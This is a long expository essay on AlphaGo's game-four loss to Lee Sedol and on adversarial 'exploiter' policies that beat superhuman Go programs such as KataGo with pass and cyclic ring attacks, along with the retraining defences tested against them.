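Lee had little chance to prepare. His memoir says that the AlphaGo games he reviewed five months before the match looked no better than an amateur's, according to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. But DeepMind had since improved the networks, the search and the hardware. In its own tests, the new version won more than half its games against the old one even after giving it three or four free moves. Lee lost the first three games.

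In game four, on 13 March, Lee played White. He took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre, which he then had to invade. Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* puts AlphaGo's lead at about ten points by the middle of the game, a comfortable margin at this level. On move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, and Lee's stones in the centre eventually broke out.

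DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said on Twitter that the output of AlphaGo's value network was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The game had therefore continued for eight moves, four of them AlphaGo's, while the program badly overestimated its position.

Google reported after the match that, according to DeepMind's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 78. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the loss to the search, which discarded the move as irrelevant because it was so unlike earlier positions. This can explain why AlphaGo didn't prepare for move 78 when choosing move 77, and why it had few earlier simulations to build on once Lee played it. But AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79, when Lee's move was already on the board, so AlphaGo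 must also have misjudged the positions that followed.

AlphaGo's search could sometimes find a good move despite its low probability. AlphaGo's most famous move of the match, move 37 in game two, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, but the search chose it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of the move from Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London. He recalls that the colleague explaining the game paused, taken aback, and that people in the room spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold. In a 2020 interview, David Silver, who led the project, said Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made an error.

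Human experts couldn't judge move 78 immediately either. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match, called it brilliant on the day, but after studying the game overnight he was convinced that it didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). In a Go forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether AlphaGo could have answered one point to the side. Lee might then have had nothing better than a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing the same point and need threats elsewhere on the board to continue. AlphaGo had many such threats, so Lee would probably have lost the fight. Others on the forum had heard that two leading professionals, Gu Li and Ke Jie, found variations that favoured Lee. On balance, the move was probably unsound against the best reply, but Lee was behind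 and needed AlphaGo to make a mistake.

AlphaGo's moves after the mistake were also poor, for two reasons. Until move 87, it chose moves based on a false estimate that its position was good. After that, it rated the game as nearly lost. Mile Gu, a researcher quoted by 9to5Google, explained that a program that only maximises its chance of winning will then prefer moves that succeed unless the opponent finds the exact answer. Against a professional, such moves usually make things worse. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

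### A gap in training or an ordinary loss?

The 4–1 score is very weak evidence of how much stronger AlphaGo was. Lee would win exactly one game of five about 41% of the time if his chance in each game were 20%, and about 20% of the time if it were 5%. A 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning a game runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, also won two of five informal games, played at a faster pace than the formal ones, against the earlier version. Occasional human wins were therefore normal against the early AlphaGo.

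Game four shows a real gap in what AlphaGo had learned. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances made it a clear favourite in a position it was losing, and the estimate stayed high as its position worsened, so it did not simply fall slightly behind a player who judged the position better. This fits the coverage explanation, because the value network learned from games that AlphaGo's own networks produced, and an invasion that began with such an unlikely move would have been rare in them. But DeepMind never published how often similar positions came up in training, so the explanation remains an inference from the result.

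These two readings are compatible, because a somewhat weaker player wins when the stronger one makes a mistake. Game four would be the start of a counter-strategy only if Lee had found a kind of mistake he could cause again.

Lee had been trying different ways to beat AlphaGo. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, suggested in slides for the University of Alberta (2016) that Lee's aggressive move 23 in the first game was meant to test the program. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes professional commentators who thought that Lee tried to unsettle AlphaGo in game one, played safely in game two and returned to his own style in game three. Redmond told Garlock that Lee had been trying to take territory first and invade late since game two, and that this had finally worked in game four.

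So Lee deliberately sought the type of position, but there is no sign that he knew how AlphaGo would misjudge move 78. After the game he said he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Years later he told a Korean television show that he had won because he was lucky (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sedol*).

Game five is the best test, because it was played two days later and DeepMind had little time for repairs. Lee again opened by taking territory. He asked to play Black, although AlphaGo favoured White, because he had already won with White and wanted to show that he could win with either colour. This made the test harder, since his game-four approach normally suits White. In the middle of the game, AlphaGo let a group of its stones die, and Redmond thought it had made a mistake similar to the one in game four.

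Fan disagrees in *Game 5*, a commentary for DeepMind that used the program's internal data. The program's estimated chance of winning had barely changed when it gave up the stones, and it later used them to gain territory elsewhere. A steady estimate isn't good evidence by itself, because the estimate had also been steady after move 78 in game four. In game five, though, it proved right, rising from 56% at move 26 to 76% at move 80 and 92% at move 144, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. One loss doesn't prove that the approach was worthless, but Lee couldn't repeat his win when he tried.

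DeepMind treated the defeat as useful information, saying in a statement reported by beSUCCESS that weaknesses are hard to find through internal evaluations alone. AlphaGo's millions of games against itself hadn't shown its developers the weakness that Lee found within four games.

### Master and Ke Jie

A new version of AlphaGo appeared unannounced on two Asian Go servers at the end of December 2016. Playing mostly under the name Master, it won 60 games in a row against professionals, including Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Most of the games were fast, so they are a weaker test of what people could do with time to think than the match with Lee. Master also played moves that professionals had been taught to avoid. Redmond said of its game against Xie Erhao that it played a move "we thought to be bad" and made it work (American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series* (2017)).

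In May 2017 the same version played Ke at normal tournament speed in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games. It won the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't mean Ke nearly won. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it gave up points to make a win safer. At the same event, five leading Chinese professionals consulted on every move against AlphaGo and also lost.

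General improvement is enough to explain these results. DeepMind later gave the version that played Lee an Elo rating of 3,739 and Master a rating of 4,858. By the Elo formula, a player as strong as the older version would win about one game in 630 against Master, and would lose all 60 online games about 90% of the time. Even a much smaller gap would leave a professional with few wins. The improvement didn't come from extra hardware, since Master ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the version that played Lee had used 48.

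DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and never released the program, so professionals couldn't practise against it for months, as Kramnik had with Deep Fritz. They played Master only in 60 online games and over a few days in Wuzhen, which leaves open whether a determined search would have found a counter-strategy. Once people had strong Go programs of their own to study, someone eventually found a way to beat them.

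### What AlphaGo Zero changed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned from random play without any human games. One network both suggested moves and evaluated positions, and the program no longer evaluated positions by playing fast games to the end. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. After 40 days of training, it won 89–11 against Master, which had been trained in much the same way but started from human games.

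The change most relevant to the error in game four was in how the policy network learned. AlphaGo Zero's network, and later KataGo's, learned to imitate its own search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.01%, but the search finds that the move is good and spends 30% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 30%, so the next search examines it much earlier. In the 2016 program, the search used probabilities learned from human play and its results could not change them, so a strong move that people rarely played would stay hard to find.

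The value estimate improved for a similar reason. In the program that beat Fan Hui, the value network learned from games played without search, so it predicted who would win if neither side searched. The program that played Lee was an intermediate step, because its value network learned from fast games with search. AlphaGo Zero learned from games in which both sides searched before every move.

These changes should make misjudgements like the one that lost AlphaGo game four less common, but self-play can still only correct errors that one side learns to exploit. DeepMind changed several things at once, including the size and design of the network, and published no test of how each version handled positions like the one after move 78. The improvement is therefore evidence for both updating and coverage, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

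### What professionals learned

Professionals have learned a lot from these programs. In the 2020 interview, Silver said that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. Professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions.

In a 2023 study, separate from their work on Korean army players, Shin and colleagues measured the effect in 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Move quality improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also more often chose moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play. Because the ratings came from a program, players who copied the programs would score well almost by definition.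 But the programs are stronger than people, so agreeing with them more often is usually a sign of better play.

These gains were too small to bring back wins in even games. A player can memorise an opening from a program, but eventually the opponent leaves the memorised sequence and the player has to calculate alone. The extra moves people learned were new only to other people, since strong programs had usually considered them already. Copying a program's style also leads to the kinds of position it evaluates most accurately. To exploit a program, a player needs a position it evaluates badly, and studying the moves it usually plays is a poor way to find one.

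Humans could still win with a head start. In December 2019, shortly after announcing his retirement, Lee played three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone head start, after HanDol overlooked a way for him to capture some of its stones. He lost the second, on even terms, and the third, again with a two-stone head start.

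## How did an amateur beat Go programs that outplay every champion?

About three years after Lee's games against HanDol, an American amateur named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free moves at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking, so he was far weaker than the professionals who had lost to such programs. He used a counter-strategy he had learned from an exploiter that Wang and colleagues, a team that included Pelrine, had built to beat KataGo.

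### A frozen target

After KataGo's creator, David Wu, released it, volunteers lent their computers to continue its training. The version the team attacked had learned from about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that its training took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a V100, a data-centre chip.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, and is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human at 512 visits. These estimates come from a chain of matches between programs and assume that a program that beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones. The paper's own attack shows that this assumption can fail, but nobody doubts that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play.

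On the board, the exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and games, it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights, which stayed fixed throughout. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

One team member inspired the project by building a position to confuse KataGo. In another hand-built position, Black can always win by connecting a few groups whenever White threatens to separate them, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the time as Black. Such positions are limited evidence of a practical weakness, because KataGo might never let an opponent reach them. An exploiter that starts from an empty board has to reach such a position and then win from it.

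### Training the exploiter

The exploiter learned much as KataGo did, except that it played its training games against KataGo instead of itself. It also learned only from its own turns, so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo.

This required a change to Monte Carlo tree search. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The exploiter's search instead sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap fails only against the correct reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that found it would reject the trap, while the modified search would estimate that the trap works 98% of the time.

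This prediction is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's own search at each of its simulated turns, but that multiplied the computation by the number of visits they simulated, so they trained with the method that needed less.

The exploiter's network was small and used about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It started from random weights, partly because the attacker had no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage unusual play. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, so training began against older, weaker versions. The exploiter moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

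### The pass attack

In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they couldn't avoid capture, and remove them before counting. The tests used computer rules, which count almost every stone left on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it.

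The team's first exploiter secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the exploiter passed too, which ended the game. Because those stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for much of the area it had surrounded. The exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the exploiter took 20.4 V100 days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

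KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its network predicted that it would win by an average of about 134 points, although the exploiter was one move away from winning by 86. The exploiter's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network could learn to predict them. That supports Wang and colleagues' conjecture that KataGo's self-play had contained too few games like these.

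A little search, 32 visits or more per move, was enough to stop this attack. At 8 visits, the exploiter won 15% of games, or 88% if the exploiter simulated KataGo's search exactly. The exploiter also lost every test game when the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new exploiter against KataGo with this rule in place. It found a much more serious weakness, unrelated to passing.

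Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The new attack starts with a small group of the attacker's stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of connected stones. The attacker gradually builds a looser ring outside, trapping KataGo's stones between two sets of enemy stones, and then fills the liberties of KataGo's ring one at a time. KataGo could save its stones by connecting them to another group or capturing some of the stones around them, but it plays elsewhere until it's too late. Capturing the ring usually wins the attacker the game.

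In one game that Pelrine analysed for the paper, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. On move 20, the exploiter began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which looked dead by normal standards. On move 74, the exploiter started to surround KataGo's stones there, which took over 100 moves. KataGo could have saved those stones until move 189. According to Wang and colleagues, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

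KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the ring, long after the last chance to save those stones.

### Why the network misjudges rings

In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it. To count a long group's liberties, the network therefore has to add them up along the chain of stones.

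In a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an early 2023 post about the attack, Wu explained how a program could miscount a group's liberties. The program might pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches any given stone by only one route. In a ring, the total can keep circulating and include the same liberties again. If a ring has 6 liberties, going round twice could give 12, and the group would look much safer than it is.

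Wu was over 70% confident that this was broadly right. He had found that breaking the ring made KataGo's error disappear in many positions, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found the same thing when they changed the colour of one or two stones, which hardly affected the score or the best move. They traced much of the difference to a few parts of the network's 26th layer, but couldn't tell whether the error began there.

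A more accurate way of counting would use more of the network's capacity, and self-play put little training pressure on KataGo to learn it. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. He said a notable case comes up in professional Go only every few years and usually makes the news.

This is strong evidence for the coverage explanation, because it identifies which positions were missing and gives a reason they were rare. The exact frequency is less certain, because Wu supported his estimate partly with the fact that KataGo's judgement improved quickly once its training included more rings. The estimate therefore isn't fully independent of the weakness it is meant to explain. The network's structure may matter too, since a different one might have learned to count correctly from the same games.

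Go programs had other weaknesses. Many misjudged ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn early, so KataGo includes separate code that reads ladders and gives the network the answer. For one very complicated opening, its developers added a large collection of variations to the training. Developers could make these repairs because people already knew about the problems, but nobody knew that an opponent could consistently force the ring.

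### Why search was not enough

The exploiter used 600 visits per move in all of these tests, and KataGo didn't have the special rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo searched about 17,000 times as much as the exploiter and lost most games. A search that large takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. With only 50 games, the exploiter's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% may be chance. To finish these games, the researchers had to run KataGo's search on many parallel threads, which makes each visit slightly less useful.

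KataGo's search couldn't correct the value network's error until it got close to the capture. Before then, the network's estimates were high whether KataGo defended the ring or played elsewhere. Like AlphaGo's search, KataGo's would also give few visits to a defensive move that the policy network rated as unlikely.

More search did improve KataGo's judgement. Pelrine took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier exploiter, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. Avoiding rings can't explain these results, since every position already contained the danger.

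But the exploiter also learned to set deeper traps. As KataGo's search grew to 131,072 visits per move during training, the exploiter was rewarded for reaching positions where the capture was further away. In a sample of games that the final exploiter won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it happened. The average was 6.4 in games where the earlier exploiter beat KataGo with far less search. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and let it search each one with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

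KataGo also reached lost positions more often than the exploiter's win rate shows. KataGo won nine of the 50 games it played at a million visits, but in five of those nine the exploiter had trapped a ring and then let it escape. The exploiter had predicted KataGo's replies without simulating its search. When the researchers simulated some of that search, the exploiter found the right move in all five positions, sometimes with only 10 simulated visits.

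These results are strong evidence that search alone does not explain lasting dominance. Search stopped the pass attack almost immediately, but the cyclic attack still worked against programs using far more search than anyone would use in a normal game.

The cyclic exploiter also took much more compute to train, about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's total. But a version trained for about half as long already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. In January 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of just over 77% against KataGo at superhuman settings. They later reached 97% after training the exploiter against versions of KataGo that searched more.

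### Other Go programs

Without further training, the same exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both are superhuman programs trained similarly to KataGo, and an earlier version of ELF had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

The exploiter won only 6.1% and 3.5% of these games, but it was still predicting its opponents' replies with KataGo's network. One of the researchers noted in a reply to the same post that a person who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. The exploiter lost to beginners, so even a few wins show that these programs share the weakness.

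Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged the rings. This suggests that the exploiter's low win rates came mostly from its training against one opponent. Keeping a program private may therefore not protect it, because an attacker could develop a counter-strategy on a public program and then use it on the private one.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine learned the method by studying the exploiter's games and played without computer help. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, lists his results in *Human games*.

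| Opponent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Program started with 3, 5 and 9 extra stones | Won at each handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was a custom version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Some press reports, including PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, named KataGo itself as the program that lost 14 of 15 games. Pelrine captured the ring in the one game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

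Pelrine won two-thirds of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the exploiter had won 6.1% of its games at up to 40,000 visits. The settings differ and the sample is small, but the gap suggests that a person who understood the idea could adapt it to a new opponent better than the exploiter could.

In his game against KataGo, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position where completing the ring was KataGo's best move. A program therefore couldn't play well by always avoiding rings, so it had to detect when one was in danger. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

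The attacker still needs the skill to keep the outer ring closed and hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises attackers to start filling the ring's liberties even if they seem certain to lose the race, because the program will often play elsewhere. Pelrine thought an intermediate player could learn the method, according to the Financial Times report quoted in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. Other players have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with cyclic attacks.

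### A novice beats the exploiter

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, won both his games against the cyclic exploiter, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and both against the pass exploiter, by more than 250 points each. The team also ran the cyclic exploiter on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo would easily beat Wang, and Wang beats the exploiter. However, the exploiter predicted its human opponents' replies with KataGo's network, which must have made it play worse against them. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the exploiter did badly even against some other versions of KataGo, including an early, much weaker one. That version seemed to survive because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened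 to save its stones.

Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the spinning-top hypothesis's claim that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The two conflict if programs that beat every human champion count as the top level of skill. The cycle shows that such a program can still be far enough from the best possible play to lose to an opponent who is novice-level in ordinary play. It doesn't show that the best possible play in Go is cyclic. Once he knew the method, Pelrine could beat KataGo and would almost certainly beat both Wang and the exploiter, so adding him to the group would leave one player who beats everyone else.

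### Objections to the result

A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that humans were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using a lot of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a player wins by knowing things the opponent doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of Pelrine's wins, but the objection still matters for predicting how long a program will stay ahead, because no one is known to have exploited the ring in the three years before the attack. If KataGo had been private and its opponents had worked without computers, its winning record might have lasted much longer.

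The programs were also frozen, so they couldn't learn from their losses. JBXKata005 fell for the same plan again and again, whereas a human professional who lost a large ring would watch for the next one. KataGo's developers started training it on such positions in December 2022, but people normally play against a fixed version of a program, so a frozen opponent is a realistic test. The weakness also wasn't specific to the version the exploiter had trained against. Pelrine's win against KataGo at 100,000 visits came against a newer network that the team expected to be at least as strong.

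The choice of rules is a better objection to the pass attack. Under human rules, the players would have removed the exploiter's scattered stones, and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, with theirs at least as common as any other, and that they had switched off its settings for more human-like play. So KataGo failed at the game it was set up to play, but the result is weak evidence about games against people. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on how the players count points, and Pelrine used it under normal conditions on KGS. However, the exploiter won with it only on boards of at least 12×12.

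A professional using KataGo for advice would probably never fall for the attack, because a strong player would see that the ring was in danger. But the professional would have to overrule KataGo, which would still be showing a winning chance above 99% and suggesting moves elsewhere.

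## Does retraining a program against known attacks close the weakness?

KataGo's developers began retraining it against the ring attack in December 2022, and within months the new networks were beating the original exploiter. Because that exploiter had learned to beat an older KataGo, testing whether the weakness had closed required training a new exploiter against the retrained program.

Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three different defences and found a new attack that worked against each. Their exploiters had the same access to the program as before. To save computation, they usually continued training an earlier exploiter instead of starting from a random one.

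### Practice on ring positions

KataGo's developers at first started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other rings that the network misjudged.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained this way for a year, and the original exploiter no longer won any games against it. Tseng and colleagues took an exploiter that had already adapted to an earlier retrained version and trained it for another 1,098 V100 GPU-days. This exploiter won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Unlike the original, it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect retraining had left fewer ways to make the attack work.

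They also trained a second exploiter, starting from an early version of the original that hadn't yet discovered rings. It found a new weakness, which they called the gift attack. The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The exploiter sets up a place where KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, then captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back immediately, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate the earlier position. The exploiter uses the extra turn to make a dead group safe.

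KataGo gains nothing by offering the two stones, even without the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. From move 206 onwards, it gave away stones harmlessly several times. It then revived one of the exploiter's groups at move 344 and another at move 366, after which it lost its lead.

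The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but stopped working when KataGo searched much more. After the team reported it, KataGo's developer, David Wu, found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the retraining hadn't created this weakness.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring exploiter's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring exploiter for only 293 V100 GPU-days. It built much larger rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

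### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers devoted only a tiny share of its training to rings, so more practice might have worked better. To test this, Tseng and colleagues started with the network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and retrained it in nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the program and trained the exploiter to beat it.

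At 256 visits per move, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against each exploiter it trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The training lowered its general strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

After the ninth round of retraining, the researchers trained the exploiter once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker always trained last in this experiment, and a tenth round would probably have taught the program to beat this exploiter too. But programs outside the laboratory also have to face attacks that their developers haven't seen.

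The researchers also trained two exploiters that had no access to the intermediate versions of the program. One used bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones separated by a one-space gap. The opponent normally can't cut the joint, because if they play on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The exploiter lets the program build a ring that includes several of these joints, surrounds it and threatens to cut one. The program connects the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the exploiter captures the whole ring. The other exploiter passed for its first few moves and then attacked a ring. *Iterated adversarial training* includes some guesses about why passing helped, but the reason is unclear.

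Both exploiters easily beat the program when it used 512 visits, but almost never when it used 4,096. Even without any search, they won more than a tenth of their games against it at 512 visits, so their own 600 visits per move were not the main reason they won.

### Replacing the network

Wu had blamed the ring weakness on the rarity of rings in self-play and on KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points. In a vision transformer, every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part, so a transformer should do better if convolution was the main problem.

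Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch for 563 V100 GPU-days, using only its own self-play games. It was weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, but at 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional. The original exploiter won only 2.5% of games against it when the transformer used 512 visits. After another 409 V100 GPU-days of training, the exploiter won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

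The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, where distance should matter less. It estimated the losing side's chance of winning at about 80%, and changing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to about 2%. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The shortage of rings in self-play remains a plausible explanation.

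Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* for a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. They trained it on a million games between strong human players, then tested it against the original exploiter from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It lost about 24% of these games, while a purely convolutional network lost 70%. But they didn't train a new exploiter against it, and the vision transformer also held up well until someone trained a new exploiter against it.

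The table shows how the new exploiters performed against all three defences. Extra training is the amount each needed beyond what its starting exploiter had already received, and dashes mark settings with no exact published figure.

| Program | New attack | Extra training (V100 days) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 91% | – | – |
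| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, same inner shape each time | 1,098 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 293 | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round exploiter | 5,114 over nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ring after passing | 211 | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 409 | – | – | 78% |

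### What a person could reproduce

Pelrine studied several of the new attacks and tried them without computer help during play. He found the gift attack easy to set up, but it worked only when KataGo played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones. He thinks that for the attack to work, KataGo has to look at that part of the board closely enough to play there but not closely enough to see what follows, and that a person can't control this balance.

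He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits using the ring attack with the same inner shape each time. He finally won by threatening a valuable capture elsewhere just when KataGo had its last chances to save the ring. The large ring was much easier, and with it he beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Beating the vision transformer was easier still, even at 65,536 visits.

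The ring attacks all look alike to a person. An amateur who understood one of them could defend against the others, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo's networks didn't generalise from one kind of ring to another, even after training on many examples.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's public training run added a larger type of network in May 2024 and switched to transformers in August 2026, according to its update log. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, so the weak play of Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers. By mid-September 2026, the run had generated more than 106 million training games.

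Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these networks against a new exploiter trained to beat it. Their ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of resistance to ring attacks. The new networks have probably learned from several years of ring positions and may well be harder to beat than the 2024 versions, but those also looked safe until someone trained an exploiter against them.

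### Does each repair raise the price of the next attack?

These results could mean that each repair makes the next attack take more effort, so that repeated repairs eventually make a program impractical to beat. They could also mean that each repair stops only the particular attack the program was trained against, and that finding a slightly different one takes about as much effort as before.

The nine-round experiment gives some evidence that exploiters take more computing time to train as the program is repeatedly retrained. In the first round, it took 238 V100 days to train an exploiter that could compete with the program at 1,024 visits per move. In the ninth round, after 1,005 V100 days, the exploiter could compete only at up to 512 visits. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers made the program play at stronger settings in later rounds and required the exploiter to win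 more often before it moved on. Retraining also seems to have made search a better defense. The original exploiter won 72% of games even when KataGo used 10 million visits, whereas the exploiters of the retrained networks won 56% or less at 65,536 visits.

The history of KataGo's public networks suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues' exploiter for the May 2023 network needed about 1,155 V100 days of extra training and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. A year later, when KataGo had practised on rings almost five times as much, an exploiter reached a 75% win rate after 293 V100 days. The later exploiter built on the earlier one, so this doesn't show that attacks came to need less compute. Luck also matters a great deal. The original exploiter made little progress for hundreds of V100 days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high search, and some exploiters in the nine-round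 experiment appear to have got stuck.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to attack successive versions of one program with the same goal each time, such as winning half the games at 4,096 visits. For each version, they would need to train several exploiters, some from scratch and some from the best earlier exploiter, and report the least compute that any successful one needed. If that amount kept rising through many repairs, and rose faster than the compute needed for the repairs, updating would be a credible explanation for lasting dominance. If it stayed flat, each repair would protect the program only until the next attack. Either way, the lowest amount researchers find is only an upper limit, because an untried attack may need less.

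Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because a repair works reliably only against attacks that already exist. This is despite the attackers needing far more compute. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 V100 days, 18 times the 282 spent retraining the program. The paper suggests that a program might become robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce those attacks, which also makes it hard for an opponent to develop them.

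### Weaknesses that developers can list

Updating a program has worked better when developers can identify exactly what is missing, as with the bet sizes that Libratus added overnight. A bet size is a single number, which makes gaps easy to find. Nearby sizes also call for similar play, so adding one size helped with bets that nobody had made yet.

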